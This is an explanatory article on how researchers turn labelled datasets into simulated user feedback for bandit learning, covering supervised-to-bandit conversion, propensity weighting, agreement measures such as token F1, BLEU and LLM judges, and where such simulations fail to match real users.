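# Simulating user feedback from labelled datasets, and how well it represents real users

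## What does it mean to simulate user feedback from labelled data?

Simulated user feedback is an approval, rejection, rating, click or comment that a computer program produces in place of a person. Researchers use it to study how an AI system would learn from its users before it has any. They usually generate it from a labelled dataset, a collection of inputs for which somebody has already recorded the correct answers. Studies of machine translation, question answering, web search and, more recently, chatbots have used simulated feedback.

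A simple example of simulated feedback uses the task of a bank's support assistant, which has to sort each customer message into one of 77 intents, such as "declined transfer" or "balance not updated after cheque or cash deposit". The public dataset Banking77 holds thousands of such messages, each labelled with its intent. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, fed 10,000 of them one at a time to general-purpose language models. The model names an intent, and a program compares it with the label and sends back a short sentence stating whether the answer was correct. In one of their examples, a customer asks about changing a PIN, the model answers "verify top up", and the program returns a message that this is wrong, without giving the correct intent.

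This simulated feedback was enough for a model to learn from, with no customers involved. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, started at 6.2% accuracy and reached 72.2% on messages it had not seen before, using only a record of its own confirmed answers in its prompt. With as many correct examples as the prompt could hold, the same model scored 86.2%.

### Labels, verdicts and bandit feedback

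The intent on file is the **gold label**, which is the answer, grade or outline that a dataset records as correct for an input. "Gold" is short for "gold standard", though the label may be wrong. The **output** is what the system produced for that input, here the name of an intent, elsewhere a translation or a page of search results. Comparing the two gives a **verdict**, a positive or negative judgement of that output. If *y* is the gold label and *ŷ* the output, the bank's verdict is 1 when *ŷ* = *y* and 0 otherwise. A verdict differs from feedback, which depends on how the customer reacts. A customer who gets a wrong answer may press a thumbs-down button, rephrase the question, ring the bank or give up.

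The learner in the bank experiment receives **bandit feedback**, which is a score for only the one output it produced. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) explains that such a learner never sees the right answer and cannot find out how a different answer would have scored. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler finds out what a machine pays only by pulling its arm. Ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, reveals the gold label every time. **Supervised-to-bandit conversion** means hiding those labels from the learner and revealing only the score for its output.

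With 77 intents, simulated feedback of "wrong" rules out one intent and leaves 76, while "right" identifies the correct one. This makes positive feedback more informative in the simulation than it often is in practice. Yuan (2026) points out in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* that a real sign of success need not reveal the gold label, as a positive verdict does in such an experiment. A customer who does not complain may have been helped by a reply that was only roughly on topic.

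### Explicit and implicit feedback

Feedback from real users is either explicit or implicit. Users give **explicit feedback** to judge the system, such as a like or dislike, a star rating, or a comment on what went wrong. **Implicit feedback** is behaviour that serves the user's own purposes and from which somebody later infers a judgement. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well chatbots learn from feedback, gives the examples of clicking the "copy" button, closing the session after seeing the response, and starting again with a similar but refined prompt. For a support desk, Yuan mentions whether a ticket reopens and whether staff have to correct its routing.

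Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. People may close a chat window because they have what they need or because they have lost patience. *Multi-Action Dialog Policy Learning from Logged User Feedback* (2023) notes that a working system would need an extra module to detect behaviour such as paraphrasing and retries, so the signal can be wrong because the detector made a mistake or because the user behaved erratically.

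### Why researchers simulate

*PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated users because studies with real ones are expensive, slow and difficult to scale. A company can collect reactions from a product in daily use, but a university group seldom has such a product. Training on live feedback also exposes users to the model's mistakes. The Qwen model misfiled 4,274 of its 10,000 training messages on its way to 72.2%, and few banks would put customers through that to test a learning method.

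Experiments with people also can't be repeated exactly. To compare two learning methods fairly, researchers would have to show both of them the same users in the same frame of mind, which nobody can arrange. A program can replay the same inputs any number of times, and Monea and colleagues kept the messages in the same order in all their experiments. *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (2020), a study of choosing between translation systems, simulates the human for this reason, to keep the work "tractable and repeatable".

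Labelled data also lets researchers check a new system's answers against the correct ones. Logs from real users record only how people reacted to the old system's answers, so when a new system gives different answers, researchers can only estimate how users would have reacted. London, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Off-Policy Learning*, converted labelled data into simulated feedback because the true answers let them compute accurate evaluation metrics. Jagerman and de Rijke (2020), in *Accelerated Convergence for Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, make the same case for web search, where they would otherwise need estimates they consider potentially unreliable.

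Jagerman and de Rijke also wanted to control how biased the clicks were. People look more at the top of a results page than at the bottom, so they click there more, whatever the quality of the results. In a simulation, one number sets the strength of this tendency, and they ran their methods at five strengths. Yuan likewise set the error rate, which is unknown in a deployed system, by reversing 10%, 20% and 30% of the verdicts on bank messages to see how much error a learner could tolerate.

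### Three ways of doing it

The bank experiment uses **direct comparison**, which checks the learner's answer against the gold label and gives the learner the result unaltered, as though the user knew the gold label and always reported honestly. *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) does the same with systems that answer a question by marking a phrase in a passage. The feedback is positive if the phrase exactly matches the one an annotator marked. Translations seldom match a reference word for word, so Sokolov and colleagues gave their learner a score derived from BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. Direct comparison takes little effort and is still in use. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) again uses Banking77 with only a right-or-wrong reward.

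A **behaviour model**, which is a set of rules or probabilities, then turns the result of the comparison into something a user might do, including nothing. Readers wouldn't rate a sentence to three decimal places, so *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* converts its exact overlap scores into ratings from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, observed that all earlier work of this kind known to them had assumed the feedback score was exactly the score the system should optimise. They distorted the score to imitate raters who disagree with one another or who find every translation poor. For web search, the behaviour model is a click model, which uses a result's relevance label and position to give the probability that a user clicks on it. The simulated user can only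 be as realistic as these rules, some of which come from observing people and some of which are guesses.

An **LLM simulator** is a large language model instructed to play the user. It is useful because it can write complaints, follow-up questions and explanations of what the user wanted. Ai and colleagues give theirs a persona with a background, a level of expertise and, where the dataset supplies them, the criteria for a good answer. The simulator writes a critique and predicts a satisfaction score, which a set of rules then converts into a like, dislike or copy action. For questions with a checkable answer, they instead compare the response with the gold label and map the score to ready-made reactions, so their benchmark combines all three methods.

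Simulated feedback depends heavily on whether the LLM simulator can read the label. A simulator that can read it mostly puts the dataset's verdict into words, so its judgement is as good or bad as the dataset's, while one that cannot substitutes the language model's own opinion for both the label and the user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) works without a label. It gives its simulators the conversation so far and a general statement of what the user wants, then checks them against what real people wrote in 4,000 conversations the simulators had not seen.

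### The assumption, and how it can fail

Generating feedback from labels assumes that a user would approve an output exactly when it agrees with the gold label. Most papers leave this assumption implicit, but *Multi-Action Dialog Policy Learning from Logged User Feedback* states it, describing a simplified scenario in which "the user always provides correct feedback". A behaviour model can loosen the assumption by having the simulated user sometimes press the wrong button, but the user's underlying judgement still comes from the label.

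**The label may be wrong.** Yuan had two language models inspect a sample of Banking77, and they found problems with 12% and 14% of the labels. In a dataset of emotions in short messages, the figures were 32% and 40%. No human checked the models' judgments, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that a program checking answers against the labels would regularly reject answers a customer would have accepted. Wrong labels can also severely damage a system that learns from the simulated feedback. Gao and colleagues started question-answering systems on 64 correct examples each and then trained them on simulated feedback. On SQuAD, which people annotated by hand, the score rose from 18 to 81.6 out of 100. On SearchQA, whose makers matched questions to web pages automatically, it fell from 34.4 to 3.1. Gao and colleagues suspect SearchQA's labels caused the drop. They are probably not the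 only cause, because a SearchQA system with 1,024 starting examples did improve, from 65.0 to 70.3.

**The user may not be able to tell whether an answer is right.** The bank's customer at least knows what she meant to ask. Gao and colleagues argue that a reader can easily check an answer highlighted in its passage. That seems fair for a short and truthful passage, and they set aside passages that are mistaken or deceitful. The assumption that users can check answers looks much weaker in other tasks. Someone who needs a translation usually cannot read the original, and someone who asks a legal question does not know the law, so they will tend to approve what sounds right. This is one reason to take seriously Gao and colleagues' warning that errors in real feedback are likely to be more systematic than randomly reversed verdicts.

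**Users may disagree with the label.** A relevance label records what an annotator thought a searcher would want. Jagerman and de Rijke hold that clicks and similar behaviour capture a person's true interest more accurately than professional annotation, and that annotation may be impractical or unethical when the search covers someone's private files. On this view, the label may be wrong when a user's behaviour doesn't match it. Users can also accept responses that the labels would count as faulty. If a user asks for a hotel's address and the assistant recites everything it knows about the hotel, the conversation may still end successfully, and the user's approval then hides a fault that a comparison with the label would catch.

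**Users may not give feedback.** *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) describes a support assistant whose reward initially came from a yes-or-no survey (1 for yes, −1 for no). The team could train only on sessions in which the user had answered, and people who answer surveys may not have the same problems or patience as those who don't. Comparing predictions directly with labels gives immediate feedback on all 10,000 bank messages, whereas Yuan notes that real feedback arrives late and is biased towards some kinds of error.

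## How does a gold label become a thumbs up or a thumbs down?

Direct comparison needs only a labelled dataset and a system to choose the outputs. The usual procedure, supervised-to-bandit conversion, has five steps.

1. Draw an input *x* from the dataset, such as a message to the bank, and set its gold label *y* aside.
2. Let a **logging policy** choose an output *a*. The logging policy is the system that answers users while the feedback comes in. It gives every possible output a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities.
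3. Compare *a* with *y*. The reward *r* is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
4. Record *x*, *a*, *r* and the probability *p* with which the logging policy chose *a*. This probability is called the **propensity**.
5. Discard *y*.

Suppose the logging policy receives the message about changing a PIN, gives "verify top up" a probability of 0.2 and picks it. The record then holds the message, "verify top up", a reward of 0 and the probability 0.2. A bank would have much the same record if a customer had pressed thumbs down. Repeating these steps over a whole dataset produces a log that researchers can use to train a new system. A system that learns as it goes, like the one in the bank experiment, makes its own choices and needs no separate logging policy.

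London and colleagues call this procedure standard and credit it to Beygelzimer and Langford's *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (2008). Beygelzimer and Langford wanted to learn from records such as a website's log of the adverts it showed and the clicks on them. Such records were rarely public, so they used 13 ordinary classification datasets instead and let the learner query the reward of one option per example.

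Later researchers mostly varied the logging policy. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, picked among the *k* options uniformly at random, so *p* was always 1/*k*. London and colleagues wanted something closer to a working product. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, they trained a simple classifier on 5,400 labelled pictures and let it choose a category for each of another 48,600. They kept it from fitting its few examples too closely, because an overconfident logging policy would rarely try any option but its favourite. They also gave a quarter of the reward for a near miss, such as "T-shirt" for a shirt.

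### Why the log includes a probability

To estimate from a log how a new system would do, researchers keep the records on which both systems make the same choice and divide each reward by its propensity. If π(*x*) is the new system's choice for input *x*, the estimate over *n* records is

(1/*n*) Σ *r* · **1**[π(*x*) = *a*] / *p*,

where the bracketed term is 1 when the choices agree and 0 otherwise. If the logging policy picked an intent with probability 0.1 and the new system would always pick it, the record counts ten times. It stands in for the nine similar messages on which the logging policy chose something else.

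Dudík and colleagues used converted data to test such estimates. They computed a classifier's real error rate from the full labels of nine datasets, then hid the labels and estimated the rate from the log 500 times. Averaged over those tries, the estimates made by dividing by the propensity were off by at most 0.006, while those made by predicting the missing rewards with a simple fitted model were off by between 0.063 and 0.281. However, the propensity-weighted estimates varied a lot between tries, with a typical error of 0.194 on the smallest dataset. Their own "doubly robust" method, which uses the weighted records to correct the predicted rewards, cut that error to 0.142.

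The difference was larger when they trained new classifiers on the logs. One learning algorithm misclassified 64% of handwritten test digits with plain weighting and 9% with the doubly robust estimates. A later paper on the method, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), states that "the original data is real-world, but exploration and partial feedback are simulated".

Weighting can't make up for options that the logging policy never tries, so each option needs some chance of selection. This is easy with ten kinds of clothing. In *Learning from eXtreme Bandit Feedback*, Lopez, Dhillon and Jordan (2020) converted datasets as large as Amazon-670K, which has about 670,000 labels. They point out that a shop would serve its customers badly if it tried out every option on them. Their method assumes that most labels are irrelevant to any given input and considers only the logging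 policy's top few choices.

### How informative is one verdict?

Suppose a system that sorts bank messages by intent handles 1,000 messages and gets 70% right. The simulated feedback is then 700 positives and 300 negatives. Each positive identifies the correct intent, just as an annotator's label would, while each negative only rules out one intent.

If all 77 intents are equally likely beforehand, a positive identifies the right one and so supplies log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits, of information. A negative rules out one intent and supplies log₂(77/76), or about 0.019 bits. All 300 negatives together supply about 5.7 bits, less than a single positive.

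That calculation exaggerates the gap, because a system that is right 70% of the time does not start from equal odds. A thumbs up on an answer it was already sure of adds little. A thumbs down can be quite useful if the system has a good second guess. If it puts 60% on one intent and 30% on another, a thumbs down on the first raises the second to 75%. But the 300 labels the system never receives all belong to messages it got wrong, where it most needs correcting.

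Language models seem to learn poorly from negative feedback. When Monea and colleagues put all of a model's past answers into its prompt, each marked right or wrong, the model barely learned. It learned well once they kept only the answers marked right. They suspect that models can learn from mistakes only by reasoning about them explicitly, which their set-up did not require.

The learner therefore depends on positives, which it gets only by answering correctly. A logging policy that picked among the 77 intents at random would earn about 13 positives from the same 1,000 messages. A language model does much better from the start because an intent's name suggests which messages belong to it. When Monea and colleagues replaced the names with meaningless labels in CLINC150, a similar dataset with 150 intents, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose only from 0.8% to 27.6%.

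Beygelzimer and Langford worked out how much the missing labels can hurt performance in the worst case. They built a system that chooses among *k* options by combining classifiers that each choose between two. Its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible system, is at most *k* − 1 times the regret of those classifiers. They proved that no method of this type can guarantee a smaller factor. The factor is 76 for 77 intents but only 1 for two options, since "wrong" then reveals the label just as "right" does.

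Approval from real customers would teach the learner less than simulated approval does. If a customer would have accepted the reply for any of three related intents, a thumbs up only narrows the 77 possible intents to those three, and a learner that treats its chosen intent as correct will sometimes be wrong. If only one customer in ten pressed a button, the 700 positives would also shrink to about 70. Learning from clean simulated feedback on an accurate system is therefore close to ordinary supervised learning with the hardest examples missing, and good results are easier to get than they would be with real customers.

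### A comparison on more than 500 datasets

Conversion takes little effort, so it can be repeated across hundreds of datasets. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) converted 525 datasets with one right answer per example, five with several right answers, and three with graded costs. In one of the graded sets, the penalty for a wrong news topic depended on its distance from a correct one in a tree of topics. They then compared methods of learning from bandit feedback, counting every mistake each method made while learning.

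The methods differed mainly in how often they explored, meaning that they tried an option other than the one currently estimated to be best. Exploring gives users some answers that the system rates below its top option. The best method overall, RegCB, calculates a range of plausible losses for each option and picks the option with the lowest plausible loss. A greedy method, which always picks the option currently estimated to be best, came a close second. On the 330 datasets held back for the final comparison, RegCB had seven more significant wins than defeats against greedy, while greedy had 54 more against a method that sometimes picks at random. Bietti and colleagues think greedy did well because the inputs were varied enough to make it try different options without deliberate exploration.

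Most of these datasets are much easier than the bank's problem, which has 77 intents. Of the 525 datasets, 404 have only two options, so every verdict reveals the label. On the 36 held-back datasets with ten or more options, RegCB and greedy performed about equally well, so RegCB's overall lead is weak evidence that it would do better on the bank's problem. The evidence against random exploration is stronger, since greedy still had seven more wins than losses against it on those 36.

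The numbers the researchers assigned to right and wrong answers also affected the ranking. They could score a right answer as −1 and a wrong one as 0, or a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1. Both schemes carry the same information, but RegCB's surplus over greedy was seven under the first and 64 under the second. The researchers also ran each method at several learning rates and kept the best for each dataset, which a company couldn't do with live users.

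Greedy methods also produce logs that are nearly useless for judging a different system later. Bietti and colleagues tried to estimate from the logs how well a purely random policy would do. The logs of the best learners gave poor estimates, while those of the method that made some random choices gave much better ones. A team that wants to reuse its feedback may therefore have to accept slower learning.

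A key limitation, according to Bietti and colleagues, is that their datasets stay the same from the first example to the last, whereas customers and their questions change over time. They attribute this to the shortage of public data from real systems. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) say the same shortage had made experiments in this field unrealistic. To address it, they published real logs in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* from ZOZOTOWN, a large online fashion shop that had run several logging policies side by side.

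### Learning to answer questions from simulated approval

By 2022 researchers were applying the conversion to pretrained language models. Gao and colleagues used SpanBERT, a small model by current standards, for their question-answering experiments. They first trained it on 64, 256 or 1,024 labelled examples, because without this training it would almost never pick a correct phrase. They then trained it on simulated feedback on its answers to the rest of the dataset.

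The reward was 1.0 if the selected phrase began and ended exactly where the annotated one did, and −0.1 otherwise. Other reward values made no significant difference. This rule is stricter than the F1 score used to measure progress, which gives credit for overlapping words. On SQuAD, the model trained on 1,024 examples had an F1 of 78.0 on the development questions, but the simulated reader approved half of its answers to the training questions.

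In **online learning** the model updates itself as the feedback arrives. For a question *q*, passage *c* and selected phrase *ŷ*, the update to the model's parameters θ is

θ ← θ + η · *r* · ∇ log π(*ŷ* | *q*, *c*),

where η is the learning rate and π(*ŷ* | *q*, *c*) is the probability the model gives to its phrase. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change that makes the phrase more likely. A reward of 1.0 moves the model that way, and −0.1 moves it a tenth as far in the opposite direction. When the phrase is right, this is the same step that supervised training on the gold label would take.

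In **offline learning**, the starting model answers every question, and training begins only when all the feedback is in. The model then goes over the same feedback three times. Because training moves the model away from the version that gave the answers, Gao and colleagues multiply each reward by the phrase's current probability divided by its original one, capped at 1. They present this as the propensity correction described above, but it is a loose version because their model always selected its most probable phrase. When they tested drawing phrases at random in online learning, scores were lower on all three datasets they tried, with 73.6 instead of 80.0 on SQuAD.

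The table shows F1 scores on six datasets before and after online learning. The last column shows the same model's F1 score after training on all the labels.

| Dataset | From 64 examples | From 256 | From 1,024 | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.0 → 81.6 | 63.7 → 82.0 | 78.0 → 85.2 | 92.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 → 67.5 | 52.4 → 67.6 | 66.2 → 70.5 | 80.0 |
| Natural Questions | 21.8 → 61.8 | 47.8 → 64.5 | 61.8 → 67.9 | 81.2 |
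| NewsQA | 20.6 → 1.1 | 42.7 → 53.1 | 55.1 → 56.3 | 71.0 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 → 17.5 | 26.7 → 20.6 | 34.2 → 62.1 | 78.6 |
| SearchQA | 34.4 → 3.1 | 57.1 → 68.4 | 65.0 → 70.3 | 83.8 |

On the first three datasets, simulated approval made up for most of the missing labels. A SQuAD model that started with 64 examples finished within four points of one that started with 1,024. Online learning helped weak models because better answers brought more approval. The SQuAD model that started with 64 examples earned approval for 5% of its answers without updates, and for 43% over a full pass when it updated along the way. When models started with 256 or 1,024 examples, offline learning did better than online learning on these datasets by up to about four points.

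### Why learning failed on some datasets

Gao and colleagues blame the labels of both TriviaQA and SearchQA, because these datasets were built by automatically matching questions with web text. People annotated NewsQA by hand, but the NewsQA paper reports that humans scored only 69.4 on it, which suggests that its labels are doubtful too.

Other results suggest that bad labels are only part of the explanation. Training on all of SearchQA's labels gave a score of 83.8, higher than on HotpotQA or Natural Questions, where learning from verdicts went smoothly. SearchQA's labels must therefore be consistent enough to learn from directly. Too few approvals can't be the reason either, since the weakest SearchQA model started with 30% of its answers approved, six times the share on SQuAD. The strict reward may have contributed, because search results for a trivia question often repeat the answer,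 and a model that selected the right words in the wrong place would get a reward of −0.1.

The choice of starting examples also affected the results. Gao and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with five different sets of 64 examples. On HotpotQA, four models rose to between 66.8 and 69.7, and the fifth, which had started at 6.7, fell to 1.4. On TriviaQA, the average dropped from 20.6 to 7.3. With 1,024 examples, every run improved on both datasets, but the TriviaQA result in the table shows an unusually large gain. The other four models started between 55.1 and 63.0 and gained only two to seven points.

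Offline learning failed on TriviaQA and SearchQA from every starting point. The SearchQA model with 1,024 starting examples, which had improved online, fell to 4.1 offline. Gao and colleagues don't explain the contrast. Perhaps training three times on the same faulty verdicts entrenched the errors, while a model learning online kept receiving verdicts on new and better answers.

### Reversing some of the verdicts

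Gao and colleagues imitated careless users by reversing a random 8% or 20% of the rewards. Where clean feedback had worked, reversing 8% barely changed the final score, but reversing 20% could make learning fail if the model started out weak, as it did on SQuAD with 64 examples. Noisy feedback also failed where clean feedback had failed.

The starting accuracy explains much of this, because a rate of user error that is harmless to a good system can ruin a poor one. The weak SQuAD model was right on 5% of the training questions. With 20% of rewards reversed, it would at first receive approval for correct answers on 4% of questions (0.05 × 0.8) and for wrong answers on 19% (0.95 × 0.2). About five approvals in six would reward a mistake, and each would count ten times as much as a rejection. The model with 1,024 examples was right half the time, so four in five of its approvals would be for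 correct answers.

Monea and colleagues got a similar result with language models, which still learned when 10% of the rewards were reversed. Both experiments reversed verdicts at random, and a later section covers the theory of random and systematic errors. Gao and colleagues also tried the distortions that Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber had designed for translation ratings, and found a negligible effect. They think this is because most answers overlap with the gold label either completely or not at all, whereas translation scores are more evenly spread.

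### Moving to a new subject without new labels

Gao and colleagues also trained a model on all the labels of one dataset and then let it learn from simulated feedback on another. This imitates a company launching a product in a field where it has no labelled data. The model's score on the new dataset rose by more than two points in 22 of the 30 combinations of old and new dataset. A model trained on SearchQA went from 45 to 84 on SQuAD, and one trained on TriviaQA went from 0.2 to 73 on HotpotQA. The second result was so surprising that they repeated the experiment with other starting models, and it held. So a model that has already learned a related task can sometimes learn from feedback even if its score is very low at the start.

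Models first trained on another dataset often did better than models first trained on a few examples from the target dataset. After learning from feedback, a model that started with SQuAD scored 75.9 on HotpotQA, compared with 70.5 for one that started with 1,024 HotpotQA examples. The SQuAD model also scored higher on Natural Questions, NewsQA and TriviaQA. Its TriviaQA score came almost entirely from its initial training, though, since feedback raised it only from 67.6 to 67.9. On SearchQA, feedback lowered its score from 23.5 to 4.2.

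Gao and colleagues describe this as adaptation without annotation, and the model received no labels from the new field. But the simulated reader used all of those labels, on up to 117,384 questions, and gave a verdict every time. A company without labels would have to get the verdicts from its customers, and members of the same team later tested this approach with real users.

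## Which agreement measure decides whether an output was good?

An answer to the bank's problem is correct if it names the right intent, but most outputs are harder to check. An answer can contain half of the gold label, a translation can express the same meaning in different words, and two different database queries can return the same rows. For such tasks, researchers have to choose an **agreement measure**, a rule that scores how closely an output matches its gold label, and then decide how high a score counts as approval.

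Both choices affect how many verdicts are wrong and in which direction. A **false negative** rejects an output that a competent person would accept, often because it is a valid answer that the label doesn't include. A **false positive** approves an output that a competent person would reject.

### Exact match and token F1

The strictest measure is **exact match by position**, which applies to systems that mark a phrase in a passage. The score is 1 if the phrase starts and ends on the same words as the annotated one, and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues used this measure for their simulated reader, and *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering* (2023) used it to choose between several question-answering models.

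**Exact match after normalisation** compares the words and ignores their place in the passage:

EM(*ŷ*, *y*) = **1**[norm(*ŷ*) = norm(*y*)],

where norm usually puts the text in lower case and deletes punctuation and articles.

**Token F1** gives partial credit. If the output and the label have *c* words in common, precision is the share of the output's words that match, *P* = *c*/|*ŷ*|, and recall is the share of the label's words that the output contains, *R* = *c*/|*y*|. The score combines them:

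F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 can give a reasonable answer and a wrong one the same score. If the gold answer is "Federal Reserve Bank of New York", the output "Federal Reserve Bank" fails exact match, though many readers would accept it. All three output words are in the gold answer, so *P* = 1. They make up half of the gold answer's six words, so *R* = 0.5 and F1 = 0.67. If the gold answer is "12 March 1987", the wrong output "12 March 1978" matches two of the three words, so *P* and *R* are both 2/3 and F1 is also 0.67.

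Researchers turn a graded score into a verdict by setting a threshold and approving any output that reaches it. The shortened name and the wrong date both pass at a threshold of 0.5 and both fail at 0.7. No threshold gives the right verdict on both. Raising the threshold can only remove false positives and add false negatives.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, measured the effect of the F1 threshold. Eight language models answered questions from four reading-comprehension datasets, and two of the researchers marked 1,288 of the answers as correct or incorrect. The average correlation between their marks and the F1 verdicts (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.45 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.40 at 0.5, 0.38 at 0.6 and only 0.24 at 0.7. Exact match had a correlation of 0.22. Short answers with one extra word may explain the drop between 0.6 and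 0.7. For example, if the gold answer is "38", the output "38 years" has an F1 of 0.67, so it passes at 0.6 and fails at 0.7.

### Sentence-level BLEU and the WMT 2017 task

For translations the usual measure is **sentence-level BLEU**:

BLEU(*ŷ*, *y*) = min(1, e^(1 − |*y*|/|*ŷ*|)) · (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^(1/4),

where *pₙ* is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference translation. The first factor lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. A translation that shared no four-word sequence with the reference would score zero however good it was, so researchers "smooth" the counts by adding a small number to them.

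In 2017 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ran a competition that used BLEU scores in place of user feedback. Amazon and Heidelberg University organised it, and Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*. Each team started with a system trained mostly on news. The system requested German product descriptions one at a time from a service on Amazon's cloud, returned one English translation of each, and received a score. The service never revealed the reference translations, and the full run covered 1,297,974 sentences. WMT (2017) had announced that the score would combine several quality measures, but the final service used smoothed BLEU against one reference.

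The references often differed from a literal translation because editors had rewritten them to suit Amazon's customers. For "Brenndauer: mindestens 40 Stunden", the reference was "40 hour minimum burn time". A correct literal translation, "burn time: at least 40 hours", shares three words and one two-word sequence with it. Its smoothed BLEU is about 0.02, though a shopper would presumably have been satisfied with it. About half of the sentence pairs had been translated from English, so their references were the English originals. Some of these were poor, such as "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine".

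Dividing the published totals by the number of sentences gives the average score per translation. Copying the German text scored 0.05. A neural system that ignored the feedback scored 0.17, and two versions of it that learned from the feedback scored 0.18 and 0.16. A neural system trained directly on product descriptions and their references scored 0.60. Some of the gap between 0.18 and 0.60 reflects real mistakes, since product descriptions contain many words that news reports lack. Some of it must reflect the editors' house style, and BLEU can't distinguish these differences in style from mistakes. Sokolov and colleagues also found that BLEU calculated over a whole test set sometimes fell while the average sentence-level score, which the systems were trained to raise, kept rising.

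BLEU scores this low are awkward to convert into thumbs up and thumbs down. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* rounds a score *s* to one of *g* + 1 ratings with the formula

(1/*g*) · round(*g* · *s*).

With *g* = 5 the possible ratings are 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1, but the higher ones rarely occur because most sentence-level scores are much closer to 0 than to 1. With *g* = 1, scores of about 0.5 or more become a thumbs up, so most of the WMT translations would have received a thumbs down. A researcher could lower the threshold until half of the translations passed, but would then be choosing the approval rate rather than measuring it.

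### Identity and execution match for database queries

Some systems turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. **Identity match** gives 1 if the query is the same as the gold query, usually after tidying up spaces and capital letters. **Execution match** runs both queries on the database *D* and compares what comes back:

EX(*ŷ*, *y*) = **1**[run(*ŷ*, *D*) = run(*y*, *D*)].

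*OptiSQL* (2026) reports both measures and prefers execution match, because differently written queries can mean the same thing. Execution match can still reject a valid query that returns the right columns in another order, or accept a wrong query that happens to return the right rows.

Both measures mark the whole query as right or wrong, so a query with one wrong town name scores the same as one that is entirely wrong. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) instead scored each part of a query separately, which lets the learner keep the parts that were right.

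### A language model as judge

The newest measure is a language model whose prompt contains the question *q*, the gold label and the output, with an instruction to decide whether the output is correct:

*v* = LLM(*q*, *y*, *ŷ*).

The judge prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses the grades correct, incorrect and not attempted. One of its examples asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, with the gold answer "Malia and Sasha". The answer "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is wrong but has a token F1 of 0.86. A judge can reject it based on the meaning of the question, and can likewise accept a shortened bank name and reject a wrong year.

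Some judges give graded scores, which again need a threshold. The judge in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives 0, 2 or 4 points for no, partial or exact alignment. It scores each answer twice, swapping the order of the answer and the reference, and the final score is the average divided by 4. Anyone converting that score into feedback has to decide whether partial alignment counts as a thumbs up.

### How often do the measures disagree with people?

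Judges agree with human graders far more closely than the word-counting measures do. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, the best of three judges, Qwen 2.5 72B, had a correlation of 0.85 with the human marks, compared with 0.40 for token F1. Exact match gave especially low scores because the models answered in phrases and sentences. On the HotpotQA dataset, it counted 7% of Mixtral 8x7B's answers as correct, compared with 85% for the Qwen judge. Exact match would probably reject far fewer good answers from a system that selects phrases from a passage.

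The Qwen judge was weakest on questions about people's jobs, where its correlation with the human marks was 0.35. One model was asked what profession two people had in common and answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", when the gold answer was "actor". The judge accepted the list, but the human grader rejected it.

In more recent checks, judges and people agreed on roughly nine verdicts out of ten. Agreement was 92.7% on 300 answers in *AMA-Bench* (2026), between 90.1% and 93.4% for the four models graded in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), and 92.8% on 3,313 list items in *ListQA* (2026). The human graders in *AMA-Bench* could see the reference answer, so its figure shows that the judge applies a label much as people do, but not that the label is right.

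Database queries are a harder test. In *ROSE*, Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 585 queries on which two experts had independently reached the same verdict, approving 426 and rejecting 159. All three judges in the table use OpenAI's o3 model, and their counts of wrong verdicts are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 figures.

| Measure | Valid queries rejected (of 426) | Wrong queries approved (of 159) | Agreement with experts |
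|---|---|---|---|
| Identity match | 422 | 0 | 27.9% |
| Execution match | 255 | 3 | 55.9% |
| Judge with the gold query (FLEX) | 119 | 4 | 79.0% |
| Judge without the gold query | 26 | 59 | 85.5% |
| Two-stage judge (ROSE) | 39 | 9 | 91.8% |

Execution match rejected 60% of the valid queries. Pei and colleagues attribute this to differences in presentation, questions with more than one reasonable reading, and mistakes in the gold queries. The judge that compared each query with the gold query made some of the same errors. Without the gold query, the judge rejected few valid queries but approved more than a third of the wrong ones. ROSE does better by first judging the query without the gold query and then using the gold query only as possible evidence against it. Pei and colleagues developed ROSE themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. The choice of model also matters.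 With DeepSeek-R1 in place of o3, FLEX agreed with the experts only 59.3% of the time.

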